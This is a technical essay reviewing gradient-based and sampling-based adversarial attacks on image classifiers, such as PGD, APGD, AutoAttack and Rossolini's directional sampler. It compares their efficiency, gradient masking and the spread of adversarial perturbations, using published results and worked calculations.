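No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models trained to resist attacks. The loss of such models is usually closer to linear, so the linear calculation should be more accurate for them. It predicts that wrong signs would reduce an attack's success more than they do on ordinary models. At 8/255, copying a random 20% of the signs would be equivalent to FGSM at 1.6/255, which a robust model should usually withstand.

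Two newer experiments suggest that gradient signs remain more useful than sizes on models with unusual or robust training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a robust model kept 54% accuracy against 100 steps of ordinary PGD, which follows the gradient's sign, under an l-infinity limit. It kept 65% when the attack followed the gradient itself. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ones trained by reinforcement learning, which makes gradients less reliable for an attacker. Against sign-based PGD at 8/255, the reinforcement-learning classifiers kept 15.8% accuracy and the conventional ones 13.4%. The difference was much larger under Euclidean attacks that use the full gradient. Neither experiment flipped signs deliberately, so they don't show how many wrong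 signs an attack on a robust model can tolerate.

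## What can sampling add to gradient-based attacks?

The basic sampler computes one gradient and draws random perturbations biased toward its sign, while projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after every small step. The better use of computation depends on how fast the gradient changes inside the l-infinity ball and whether it contains useful information at all.

### PGD, momentum and adaptive steps

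*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established PGD as a general test for attacks that use only gradients. A PGD run has four steps.

1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every component by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any component that has left the ball or the valid input range, and go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

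In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), slightly simplified, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where Π stands for the clipping in step 4. With a limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a component needs four steps to get from its original value to the edge of the ball, and eight to cross from one edge to the other. A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds if any run does.

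MI-FGSM adds momentum. It keeps a running sum v of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

v ← γv + g/‖g‖₁, then x ← Π(x + α·sign(v)).

The decay factor γ sets how long old gradients affect v. If a gradient component keeps changing sign, its contributions to v largely cancel, so one unusual gradient is less likely to reverse the attack's direction.

PGD's results depend heavily on the step size α, which the attacker has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that choice with Auto-PGD (APGD). APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, uses momentum, and checks its progress at preset steps. In a 100-step run, the first checks come after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and later checks are closer together. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the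 loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the strongest single PGD version. Changing the loss to Croce and Hein's alternative had a larger effect, lowering the average under APGD to 48.5%. Their loss divides the gap between the true class's score and the best other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

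Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, runs APGD with both losses, then FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and then Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

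### A nearly linear loss

If the loss is linear, FGSM should be the best attack, because no other corner of the l-infinity ball gives a higher loss. The gradient has the same signs everywhere in the ball, so PGD reaches the same corner, but more slowly.

Models trained to resist attacks come closest to this case. Benchaira and Cherif (2026), in *SA-FGSM*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 WideResNet at 8/255. The model misclassified 30.9% of images under FGSM and 35.1% under 100 steps of PGD, including images it would have misclassified without an attack. PGD's 99 additional gradients therefore raised the error rate by about four percentage points.

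### A curved loss

PGD can correct its direction when the loss curves. In the earlier four-component example, with gradient (3, −1, 2, −0.5), moving the first and third components by the full ε in the gradient's direction caused an interaction that lowered the loss by 5ε. Suppose this penalty is proportional to the product of the two moves.

With steps of ε/4, PGD moves both components to ε/2 in two steps. The slope of the third component is now 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, so PGD reverses that component while the first continues. After four steps, the first component is at ε and the third is back at its original value. The loss has risen by 4.5ε, compared with 1.5ε for FGSM and 2.5ε for the best corner. Four gradients take as much computation as 12 forward passes, again counting a backward pass as two. The sampler could use the same computation for one gradient and nine draws, which would have a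 62% chance of finding the best corner at β = 0.6.

PGD's advantage should be larger for real images. On CIFAR-10, computing a gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes and gives the slope of the loss along all 3,072 input dimensions. Three random draws would use the same compute and give only three loss values. PGD should therefore outperform sampling on a curved loss, unless it tends to get stuck at local maxima that are much lower than others elsewhere.

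The evidence suggests that this is uncommon. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes PGD runs from 100,000 random points around each example. The runs ended at similar loss values, with none much higher than the rest. Small differences in loss can still determine whether an image crosses the decision boundary. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then added 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images, so chance may explain a point or two of the drop. The search also took up to 100,000 gradients per image.

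Restarts therefore take a lot of computation to add variety. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) instead makes PGD's step size random, and reports better results than classical PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation. PGD could also start from the sampler's draws. These would have a higher loss than uniform starting points, but they would lie closer together, so restarting from them would add less variety.

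### Simulated annealing before FGSM

Benchaira and Cherif argue that PGD does get trapped on low peaks, and that random search can free it. Their attack, SA-FGSM, first runs simulated annealing, a random search that here starts from no perturbation. Each iteration adds Gaussian noise to the current perturbation and clips the result to the ball. The search always accepts an improvement. So that it can leave a local peak, it also accepts a worse candidate with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. The attack then computes one gradient at the best point found, takes a gradient-sign step of size ε and clips again.

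The fastest version, with 20 annealing iterations, reached a success rate of 85.8% on the robust WideResNet. APGD with 100 gradients reached 35.0% and took about 20 times as long. There are strong reasons to doubt these numbers, which would overturn most published measurements of robustness if they were right.

Without annealing, SA-FGSM is just FGSM, which scored 30.9%, so twenty small random changes would have to account for the other 55 points. But more annealing lowered the score slightly, to 84.7% with 50 iterations and 83.3% with 81 iterations and larger noise. Every gradient attack succeeded less often on the WideResNet than on the smaller ResNet-18, while SA-FGSM succeeded much more often (85.8% against 65.1%).

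The algorithm as printed also searches in the wrong direction. It maximises the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so it looks for points where the model is more confident in the right answer. The formula may be a misprint, because elsewhere the paper describes minimising this quantity. The reported times conflict too. One table gives the fastest version an average of 139 milliseconds per image, while the results for the four individual models average about 60. SA-FGSM's results are more likely to come from an evaluation error than a breakthrough, and they should not count as evidence for random search until someone reproduces them.

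### Sampling the points where the attack takes gradients

The evidence for using randomness is stronger in attacks that compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and try it on others. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues extended MI-FGSM to build such an attack. Before each of its ten steps, the attack sums the gradients at 20 points near the current image and uses the sum to update the momentum.

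The experiment compared three ways to pick those points. Plain random sampling moves each component by a random amount of up to 2ε in either direction. Gradient-Guided Sampling draws the sizes from the same distribution but takes the signs from the gradient at the previous point. A third version takes the signs from the sum of all gradients since the current step began. The points may lie outside the ball because the attack only computes gradients there and keeps the actual perturbation within 16/255.

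| Signs of the sampled moves | Success on the surrogate (ResNet-50) | Average success on eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Sum of gradients so far | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Previous gradient | 99.3% | 79.9% |

All three versions use 200 gradients per image, so the gain of 16 points over random sampling comes from the signs alone. No other experiment isolates the effect of a sign bias in sampling this well. But the experiment tested only the extremes, with signs either all random or all copied. The attack samples points at which to measure a gradient, whereas the basic sampler draws candidates for the final perturbation.

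The poor result for summed gradients shows that a bias can be too persistent. As the sum grows, each new gradient flips fewer of its signs, and the later points all lie in nearly the same direction. Niu and colleagues found that the later gradients then closely resembled their average, so these gradients added little new information.

Ordinary MI-FGSM averaged only about 29% success on the eight other models, but it used a twentieth as many gradients. PGN is a fairer comparison because it also samples nearby points and looks for regions where the loss is flat. It averaged about 74%. In another test with three surrogates, Gradient-Guided Sampling lowered the average accuracy of five commercial multimodal models from 79.2% to 47.5%, while PGN lowered it to 56.8%. These results don't show that sampling helps when the attacker has the target's own gradients, since MI-FGSM already succeeded on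 99.8% of images on the surrogate itself.

### Masked gradients

A masked gradient may be exactly zero. This happens with the cross-entropy loss when a model gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. Croce and Hein found that almost every component of the gradient was zero in one CIFAR-10 defence, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD much stronger without changing any of the model's predictions. The sampler would have failed in the same way, because a zero gradient has no signs to copy and the loss was too flat to rank the failed candidates. Using a different loss solves both problems.

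A nonzero gradient can do more damage if its signs are wrong. Suppose that the loss is roughly linear across the ball, but that the gradient at x matches the sign of the true slope in only a fraction q of the components, regardless of their size. The mean rise from one draw is then

β(2q − 1)ε‖g‖₁,

where g now contains the true slopes. If q is below one half, every increase in β lowers the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image with q = 0.48 and Gaussian slopes, the best of 1,000 uniform draws raises the loss by 3.2 standard deviations of a uniform draw. With β = 0.5, the best of 1,000 raises it by only 1.9.

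In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that an Inception v3 classifier trained on single-step attacks had misleading gradients. The gradients were larger on average than an ordinary model's, but sharp curvature close to each image made them point in poor directions. The researchers therefore spent half the perturbation budget on a random step and the other half on a gradient-sign step from there. Some later attacks also do this.

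They tested this on ImageNet with a limit of 16/256, using gradients that lead towards the class the model considers least likely.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks | Inception ResNet v2 trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% errors | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
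| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the local gradients of the trained Inception v3 were "worse than random directions", since a random first step beat a gradient first step. The other model trained this way also had poor gradients, but a gradient first step still beat a random one.

If the random step's signs are unrelated to those of the later gradient, the two half-steps cancel in about half of the components and add up to ±ε in the rest. On a linear loss, this halves the average increase in loss compared with FGSM, as β = 0.5 does for the sampler. The attack still did better than a single gradient step on all the models tested, including ordinary ones, so computing the gradient at a better point more than made up for the lost strength.

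On models with masked gradients, the basic sampler should therefore lose to PGD with a random start. Croce and Hein's results also suggest this. Ordinary PGD beat APGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where the best step size was 2ε. A step that large moves every component to an edge of the ball, so apart from clipping at the valid input range, PGD jumps from corner to corner and recomputes the gradient at each. Corners can therefore be good places to search on such models if the attack does not keep relying on the gradient at x.

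Training on a single-step attack can leave a model vulnerable to multi-step attacks, even if the single-step attack includes a random step. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST model on their new attack of this kind. The model correctly classified over 90% of that attack's examples, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD.

### Signs compared with full gradients

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) gives a case where masking depended on the norm. Its CIFAR-10 classifiers received a reward when a label sampled from their output was correct. Against l-infinity PGD at 8/255, they kept 15.8% accuracy, barely more than the 13.4% of conventional classifiers. Against PGD with a Euclidean limit of 2, they kept 69.05%, compared with 17.59% for the conventional ones.

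The second attack missed successful perturbations that were within its limit. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 components by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so every perturbation the first attack could use also fits within the second attack's Euclidean limit of 2. Successful perturbations therefore existed for at least 84% of the images, but the second attack found them for only 31% because of gradient masking, which caused the apparent robustness.

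The researchers' explanation is that taking the sign discards the information that reinforcement learning disrupts. The main reason may be the relative sizes of the gradient's components. If a few components have large slopes that change from one step to the next, they dominate a full-gradient step, while a sign step gives every component the same weight. The size of the whole gradient can't be the main reason, because Euclidean PGD also rescales each gradient to a fixed length. During the attack, successive gradients of the conventional model had a cosine similarity of 0.8, compared with about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning model, where the negative value means that the attack was partly undoing its own steps.

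This supports copying signs and ignoring sizes, as the sampler does with a single β, but the comparison was confounded. The Euclidean attack took 250 steps and the l-infinity attack took 100, and their balls had different shapes. Comparing sign steps with full-gradient steps inside the same ball would test this directly.

The AutoAttack results agree with those for l-infinity PGD. After both APGD attacks, accuracy was 13.7% for the reinforcement-learning model and 13.6% for the conventional one. Adding Square Attack lowered accuracy to 12.0% and 11.6%. The researchers treat these lower figures as the result of Square Attack alone, but they are probably cumulative, because accuracy never rises from one attack to the next and the figures for FAB are identical to those for the attack before it. If so, Square Attack's random search fooled each model on about 2% of all images after the gradient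 attacks had failed on them. The drop was about as large for the conventional model, so it is not a sign of extra masking in the reinforcement-learning model.

Only the benefit of combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training held up in all these tests. Accuracy after the full AutoAttack suite was 32.4% for the combination, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone.

### Defences whose gradients change from run to run

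Some defences add randomness to the model, so that the same image produces a different gradient each time. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 26/255, to every input. It also inserts small trained modules into a robust network and smooths the noisy image with a filter before the network classifies it.

Ye and colleagues computed 32 gradients for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, with new noise each time and no filter. The average cosine similarity between two gradients for the same image was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.00095 with the modules. With the modules, a step that raises the loss under one draw of noise is therefore almost useless under the next.

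To find one perturbation that works under most draws of noise, the attacker needs the gradient of the average loss. The usual method, expectation over transformation, averages K gradients computed with independent noise. The squared error of this average is V/K, where V is the variance of a single gradient. If the gradients have similar lengths, a cosine similarity of 0.00095 means the shared part accounts for about a thousandth of a gradient's squared length. The attacker then needs to average about 1,050 gradients before the shared part is as large as the remaining noise.

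The table compares this calculation with the measured accuracy of the unfiltered defence under 20 steps of PGD. Calculating the share of correct signs also requires assuming that the gradient and its errors are normally distributed.

| Gradients averaged per step | Calculated cosine similarity to the true gradient | Calculated share of correct signs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% | 74.9% |
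| 20 | 0.14 | 54% | 70.3% |
| 30 | 0.17 | 55% | 68.7% |
| 1,050 | 0.71 | 75% | not tested |

Accuracy was still falling at 30 gradients, the most that Ye and colleagues tried. The filtered version's accuracy fell only from 80.5% with 5 gradients to 79.7% with 30, but they did not report how similar its gradients are. AutoAttack left the filtered version at 76.1%, compared with 47.0% for the original robust network. Square Attack left it at 75.7%, using 5,000 scores per image, each averaged over 20 runs of the model. When an attack without gradients does as well as the best gradient attack, there is reason to suspect masking. The defence's true robustness is probably lower than these figures, though no one has measured by how much.

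Averaging gradients should beat sign-biased sampling here, provided that the attacker can compute thousands of gradients at each step. A single gradient has only 52% of its signs correct, so an attacker should follow it only loosely, which is a reason to sample. But the noise also affects the candidates' scores. Testing 1,000 candidates with 20 runs each takes 20,000 forward passes. The same computation could produce about 6,700 gradients, and by the calculation above, their average would have about 88% of its signs correct.

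Repeated sampling against a randomized model also produces false successes. If noise alone causes an error in 5% of runs, an attacker who tests 100 harmless candidates has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one misclassification. The basic sampler would stop at the first one and record a success. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this problem by fixing the noise in advance for each series of attacks. For their PGD tests, Ye and colleagues instead evaluated each finished image on 16 fresh draws of noise and reported the average accuracy.

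## Do random perturbations near an adversarial one also fool the model?

Sign-biased sampling can work only if many perturbations that partly resemble an adversarial one also fool the model. The model usually stays fooled when noise is added to a successful perturbation, but usually not when noise replaces most of the perturbation to keep the total within the same limit. The sampler's noise replaces the perturbation rather than adding to it, since every wrong sign removes part of FGSM's effect.

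### Noise on top of a perturbation

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports 125 experiments that each added Gaussian noise to an adversarial image and counted how many noisy copies kept the same label. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all the copies left the adversarial region. With a simple logistic model of MNIST digits, however, a little noise returned a larger share of the adversarial images to the correct class.

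Random perturbations near an adversarial one would also fool a model whose loss was linear. On a standard ImageNet input, random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation typically moves the image only 1/388 of that length along the gradient, so adding it barely weakens the attack.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) also finds that adding random noise to an adversarial example is very unlikely to restore the correct label. It also proves that the adversarial examples near an image can occupy an exponentially small share of the space. Both results can hold because, if the boundary between two classes is flat, random noise rarely moves an image far enough towards the boundary to cross it, whichever side the image starts on.

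### Rossolini's directional sampler

Rossolini replaced most of the perturbation instead. The method runs an ordinary attack on an image and takes v, the attack's perturbation rescaled to a Euclidean length of 1. It then draws

ξ = κv + z,

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every component. The number κ, called the concentration, sets how far the noise shifts towards v. The last step rescales the draw to the surface of the ball:

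δ = εξ/‖ξ‖.

Here ‖ξ‖ is the norm that defines the ball, so the same method works for l-infinity and Euclidean limits. At κ = 0 the draws are pure noise, and as κ grows they approach the attack's direction.

Directional perturbation risk is the probability that such a draw makes the model err. Rossolini estimated it from 256 draws per image, using 2,000 ImageNet images and four networks (ResNet-50, WideResNet-101, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B). As κ grows very large, the noise stops mattering and the risk approaches the attack's ordinary success rate.

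To compare attacks at one level of noise, Rossolini chose κ* = d^(1/4), where d is the number of input components. This is about 19.7 for ImageNet and 7.4 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a shift of 19.7 is small compared with the length of the noise vector z, which is about √d, or 388. The average cosine similarity between a draw and v is therefore only 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, and the similarity would approach zero as d grows.

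### How κ translates into β

For an FGSM perturbation, v is the gradient sign divided by √d. The shift therefore moves every component by κ/√d in the gradient's direction before the noise comes in. The component keeps the gradient's sign unless the noise outweighs this shift, so the probability of agreement is Φ(κ/√d), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting this equal to (1+β)/2 gives

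β = 2Φ(κ/√d) − 1.

If an attacker kept only the sign of each component in Rossolini's draws and set that component to +ε or −ε to match, the result would be the basic sampler with this β.

| Concentration κ | Matching β, ImageNet | Matching β, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| κ* (19.7 or 7.4) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.56 | above 0.99 |

On ImageNet, 52% of the signs agree with the gradient's at κ*. Ilyas and colleagues copied 20% of the signs in their experiment, which corresponds to a κ of about 98. The conversion holds only for FGSM directions, because the components of a PGD perturbation differ in size.

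### Is κ* close to uniform noise?

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 along v, so κ is also the number of standard deviations by which the average biased draw is shifted towards v. At κ*, an unbiased draw lands that far towards v about once in 20 trillion draws on CIFAR-10 and once in 10⁸⁶ on ImageNet. Rossolini's description of failures at κ* as "statistically plausible" under uniform noise is therefore true of the length of the shift, but not of its effect on the model.

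The paper also compares the method with up to 700,000 uniform samples, but plots the results without giving exact rates. By the same calculation, the best-aligned of 700,000 uniform draws is about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean in its alignment with v. A single draw at κ = 4.8 is equally aligned with v on average, and κ* on ImageNet is four times higher. Franceschi and colleagues showed that taking more uniform draws would change little.

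Rossolini also supports κ* with a rank correlation. The images most at risk under uniform noise also tended to be most at risk at low κ, and this agreement was still fairly strong at κ*, though it had begun to fall quickly. For ImageNet, the l-infinity version of this test used a limit of 16/255. A rank correlation compares the order of the images, not their level of risk, so it can be high even if biased draws fool the model far more often than uniform ones. Rossolini does not present κ* as optimal, and the ranking of attacks does not depend on its exact value.

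### Strong attacks scored worst at κ*

The table gives results for an l-infinity limit of 8/255. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and DN is Rossolini's own attack.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Risk at κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | PGD-20 | 100% | 3.1% |
| | FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| | DN | 99.5% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | PGD-20 | 100% | 3.2% |
| | FGSM | 73.7% | 10% |
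| | DN | 93% | 13% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | PGD-20 | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| | FGSM | 59.9% | 6.4% |
| | DN | 72.8% | 7.6% |

FGSM succeeded on fewer images than PGD, but random draws biased towards FGSM's perturbation fooled the models three to five times as often as draws biased towards PGD's. FGSM also needed a lower κ to reach an average risk of 25%. On ResNet-32, κ was 17 for FGSM and 44 for PGD-20.

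Draws at κ* are weaker evidence than they seem for Rossolini's conclusion that PGD exploits extremely narrow regions around its perturbations. Such a draw is nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so it tests little of the perturbation's neighbourhood. Because it moves only slightly along v, whether it fools the model depends mostly on how steeply the loss rises along v close to the original image. FGSM chooses its direction by that criterion. PGD follows later gradients, and its final perturbation may point in a direction where the loss rises steeply only further out.

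The results for MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps, fit this explanation. Its running sum of gradients probably keeps its steps closer to the first gradient. On ResNet-32 it succeeded on 99.7% of images and still had a risk of 10.3% at κ*, about the same as FGSM's. So a stronger attack is not necessarily worse for sampling.

Under either explanation, the gradient sign at the original image is a better direction for sign-biased sampling than the signs of a finished PGD perturbation, unless the bias is so strong that the noise is negligible. PGD then has the higher success rate. On ImageNet, Rossolini found that PGD took the lead only at κ above 300.

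### Why the l-infinity figures do not carry over to corners

The paper's appendix on sampling confirms that the method divides each draw by its norm, which under an l-infinity limit is the size of the largest component. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, so scaling it to ε leaves the others with a typical (root-mean-square) size of about 0.2ε. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer components, the typical size is about 0.27ε.

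These draws are on the surface of the ball but far from its corners, whose Euclidean norm is almost five times as large. Noise spread evenly over the surface would have components with a typical size of 0.58ε, so the method's starting point at κ = 0 is also weaker than true uniform noise. According to the appendix, the draws are not exactly uniform for norms other than the Euclidean one, but the approximation is good enough in high dimensions. That argument covers the variation in norm between draws, which is indeed small, but not the draws' reduced size.

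Because of the loss of size, an average draw around the FGSM direction at κ* on ImageNet moves each component only 0.011ε the right way. If the loss is linear, this is as strong as FGSM with a limit of 0.09/255. A corner with the matching β of 0.04 would be as strong as FGSM at 0.32/255, almost four times as much. Even at κ = 300, the average movement is about 0.15ε, compared with 0.56ε for corners. Corner sampling would therefore probably fool the models at a higher rate than Rossolini's l-infinity risks, although corners also carry more noise and nobody has run the comparison.

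The Euclidean experiments are a better guide because every draw has the full permitted length, whatever κ is. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.0 is as long as one that reaches a corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 4.6/255. With that limit on length, the risk at κ* on ResNet-32 was 23.1% for FGSM, 10.8% for PGD-20 and 43% for DN. On VGG-16 it was 19.4%, 7.8% and 28.9%. The risk was again much higher for FGSM than for PGD, so the l-infinity rescaling cannot fully explain the difference. These figures still come from Gaussian draws whose components vary in size, and the Euclidean attacks need not point along the gradient's sign.

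### The DN attack

Rossolini's directional noisy (DN) attack searches for a perturbation whose noisy versions also fool the model. It first computes the gradient at the original image, without noise. At each later step, it draws several samples around the direction of the current perturbation, with a concentration κ_adv that the attacker sets. It averages the loss gradients at those samples, takes a step along the average, and projects the result back into the ball.

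DN had the highest risk at κ* in every ImageNet configuration, and FGSM often came second. PGN, the attack from the transfer experiments that searches for flat regions of the loss, did better than PGD, but mostly at high κ. This suggests that a flat loss around a perturbation does not make distant noisy versions of it fool the model.

The attacker can accept a lower success rate in exchange for greater spread. On ResNet-32 at 8/255, raising κ_adv from 10 to 100 increased DN's success rate from 93% to 99.9% and lowered the risk at κ* from 13% to 9.7%. On ImageNet, any value between 50 and 100 worked about equally well. Values of 200 or more made DN behave like PGD. In terms of signs, 50 to 100 corresponds to a β of only 0.10 to 0.20 on ImageNet, so DN worked well when it measured gradients quite far from the current perturbation.

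With κ_adv = 0, DN measures its later gradients under pure noise. In this setting, it was weakest at high κ, and most of its success came from the first step, which has no noise. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' earlier transfer experiment, where sampling in biased directions worked better than sampling in random ones.

DN is a gradient attack, and with ten steps and ten samples per step it computes up to about 100 gradients, compared with 20 for PGD-20 and one for FGSM. Raising either setting above ten brought little improvement. DN succeeded slightly less often than PGD-20 against ResNet-50, but it has the advantage of finding a wider spread of failures.

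### Random directions within an adversarial subspace

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for many adversarial directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the model's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They then drew 100 random mixtures of these directions and measured how far the image had to move along each mixture to reach another class.

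The distance grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and the mixtures usually met the boundary not much further out than the individual directions did. The researchers take this as evidence against the older view that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on sharp spikes of the boundary. They also found that adversarial training flattened the boundary near images.

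Their averages exclude every mixture that left the valid pixel range before reaching the boundary. For the ordinarily trained network, as few as 40% of the mixtures remained. Many of the excluded mixtures probably combined adversarial directions with the wrong signs and so pointed away from the nearest boundary. The distances were also Euclidean rather than l-infinity.

The result is consistent with the failure of plain random noise, because 50 directions span only a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space. A random direction in the full space has only about 13% of its length inside such a subspace, and the rest is largely wasted. A sampler could avoid this waste by mixing many known adversarial directions, but finding each one would first require a full optimisation.

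### Adversarial sparsity

Rossolini's measure adds noise to an adversarial perturbation. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) instead start from noise and measure how much of it an attacker must correct. Computing their measure, adversarial sparsity, takes four steps for an l-infinity limit.

1. Draw a random corner of the ball and put the input components in a random order.
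2. Let PGD change the first m components in that order, and hold all the others at their random values.
3. Find the smallest m at which PGD succeeds, by binary search.
4. Repeat with other corners and orders, 100 times per image, and average.

A low number means the attacker can find a successful perturbation almost anywhere in the ball. The table shows averages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, taken only over images where the model is vulnerable.

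| Model | Robust accuracy | Sparsity | Share of the 3,072 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 56.8 | 1.8% |
| The same, with JPEG compression of inputs | 0% | 80.9 | 2.6% |
| ResNet-18 trained on patchworks of several images (RICAP) | 0% | 105 | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples | 47.2% | 277 | 9.0% |
| A larger, more robust WideResNet | 65.8% | 202 | 6.6% |

For the ordinary network, correcting 57 randomly chosen components was enough on average, even though the other 3,015 were random. This is close to what the sampler does. If PGD only copied the gradient's signs into the free components, the result would be the draw that Ilyas and colleagues used, with β = m/d, or about 0.02 for the ordinary network and 0.09 for the PGD-trained one. PGD does better than copying because it computes new gradients at the noisy point and fits the free components to the noise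 in the others, so the sampler would usually need a larger β. The number of components needed also varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 52.8 on the ordinary network, nearly as large as the average.

The first three models in the table all have a robust accuracy of zero, so they differ in sparsity but not in attack success rate. JPEG compression and RICAP training do not stop PGD, but they make successful perturbations harder to find from a random start. Another preprocessing defence, feature squeezing, raised sparsity only to 60.1. Olivier and Raj argue that some defences dismissed as broken do remove part of the danger, and that masked gradients, the usual explanation, do not account for all of their effect. The evidence for this is weak, since none of these preprocessing defences raised sparsity noticeably under a Euclidean limit.

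Of the two robust models, the WideResNet has the higher accuracy but the lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects images with few successful perturbations. This leaves only the more vulnerable images in the average, so average sparsity falls even though the model has improved.

Sparsity also doesn't measure how many perturbations succeed, because it depends on where the successful corners lie as well as how many there are. Olivier and Raj show that if k successful corners are scattered at random, average sparsity is at most slightly more than d − log₂k and at least a quarter of it. Under that assumption, a sparsity of 57 would suggest that very roughly one corner in 2⁵⁷ succeeds, but successful corners are unlikely to be scattered at random. Suppose a corner fools the model exactly when one particular component is +ε. Half of all corners then succeed. The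 random corner has the wrong value there half the time, and in those cases PGD cannot succeed until that component is free, which takes 1,536 components on average. Average sparsity is therefore about 768, nearly three times the figure for the PGD-trained network.

### From the spread of failures to the number of draws

Both measures describe how widespread a model's failures are. Because they are averages, estimating an attack's efficiency from them also requires knowing how the risk is distributed across images. For example, FGSM's risk at κ* on ResNet-50 is 14.4%. If each image had that risk, 100 draws would fool the model on practically every image. If instead 14.4% of the images failed on every draw and the rest never did, 100 draws would fool the model on no more images than one draw.

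Rossolini's results on model confidence point towards the second case. With the DN attack at κ = 5, the images with a risk near 1 were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence, while confident predictions had a risk near zero. At κ = 20, about κ* on ImageNet, high risk spread to somewhat more confident predictions, more so for the ResNets than for the transformer. It reached many of the confident ones only at κ of 50 or more. Repeated draws at a weak bias would thus mostly succeed on the same fragile images, which a single FGSM step probably fools anyway.

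These measurements also require computation that an attack doesn't, since an attacker would stop at the first success. The risk estimate needs a finished attack to supply v, then 256 forward passes for each κ. Measuring sparsity with 100 corners, ten search steps and 20 PGD steps takes 20,000 gradients per image.

An attacker needs to know how often a nearby draw succeeds after the unperturbed attack has failed. FGSM failed on 9.1% of the images in the ResNet-50 test, and further draws could raise its success rate only by fooling the model on those images. Neither paper reports the risk for such images separately.

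## How do random-search attacks find perturbations without gradients?

Random search changes its best candidate so far and keeps the change only if it improves the score, whereas the sign-biased sampler draws each candidate independently. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose Square Attack uses random search, point out that it is iterative and therefore differs from random sampling inside the ball. Rastrigin introduced the method in 1963, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes it as hill climbing. The other common approach for attackers who see only the model's scores is to estimate the gradient from queries.

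### Why small improvements add up

Suppose the loss is linear, and the search starts at a random corner of the l-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image. Each proposal flips the sign of one randomly chosen component. If the sign was wrong, the loss rises and the search keeps the flip. If it was right, the loss falls and the search undoes the flip. Every component that the search has tried at least once therefore has the correct sign from then on. After t proposals, the expected rise in loss, as a share of FGSM's, is

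1 − (1 − 1/d)ᵗ.

With d = 3,072, this is 28% after 1,000 queries and 96% after 10,000. If the gradient's components follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 uniform random draws achieves about 7% of FGSM's rise, and the best of 10,000 about 9%. Random sampling improves so little because each draw has to get many signs right at once, whereas the search can correct them one at a time.

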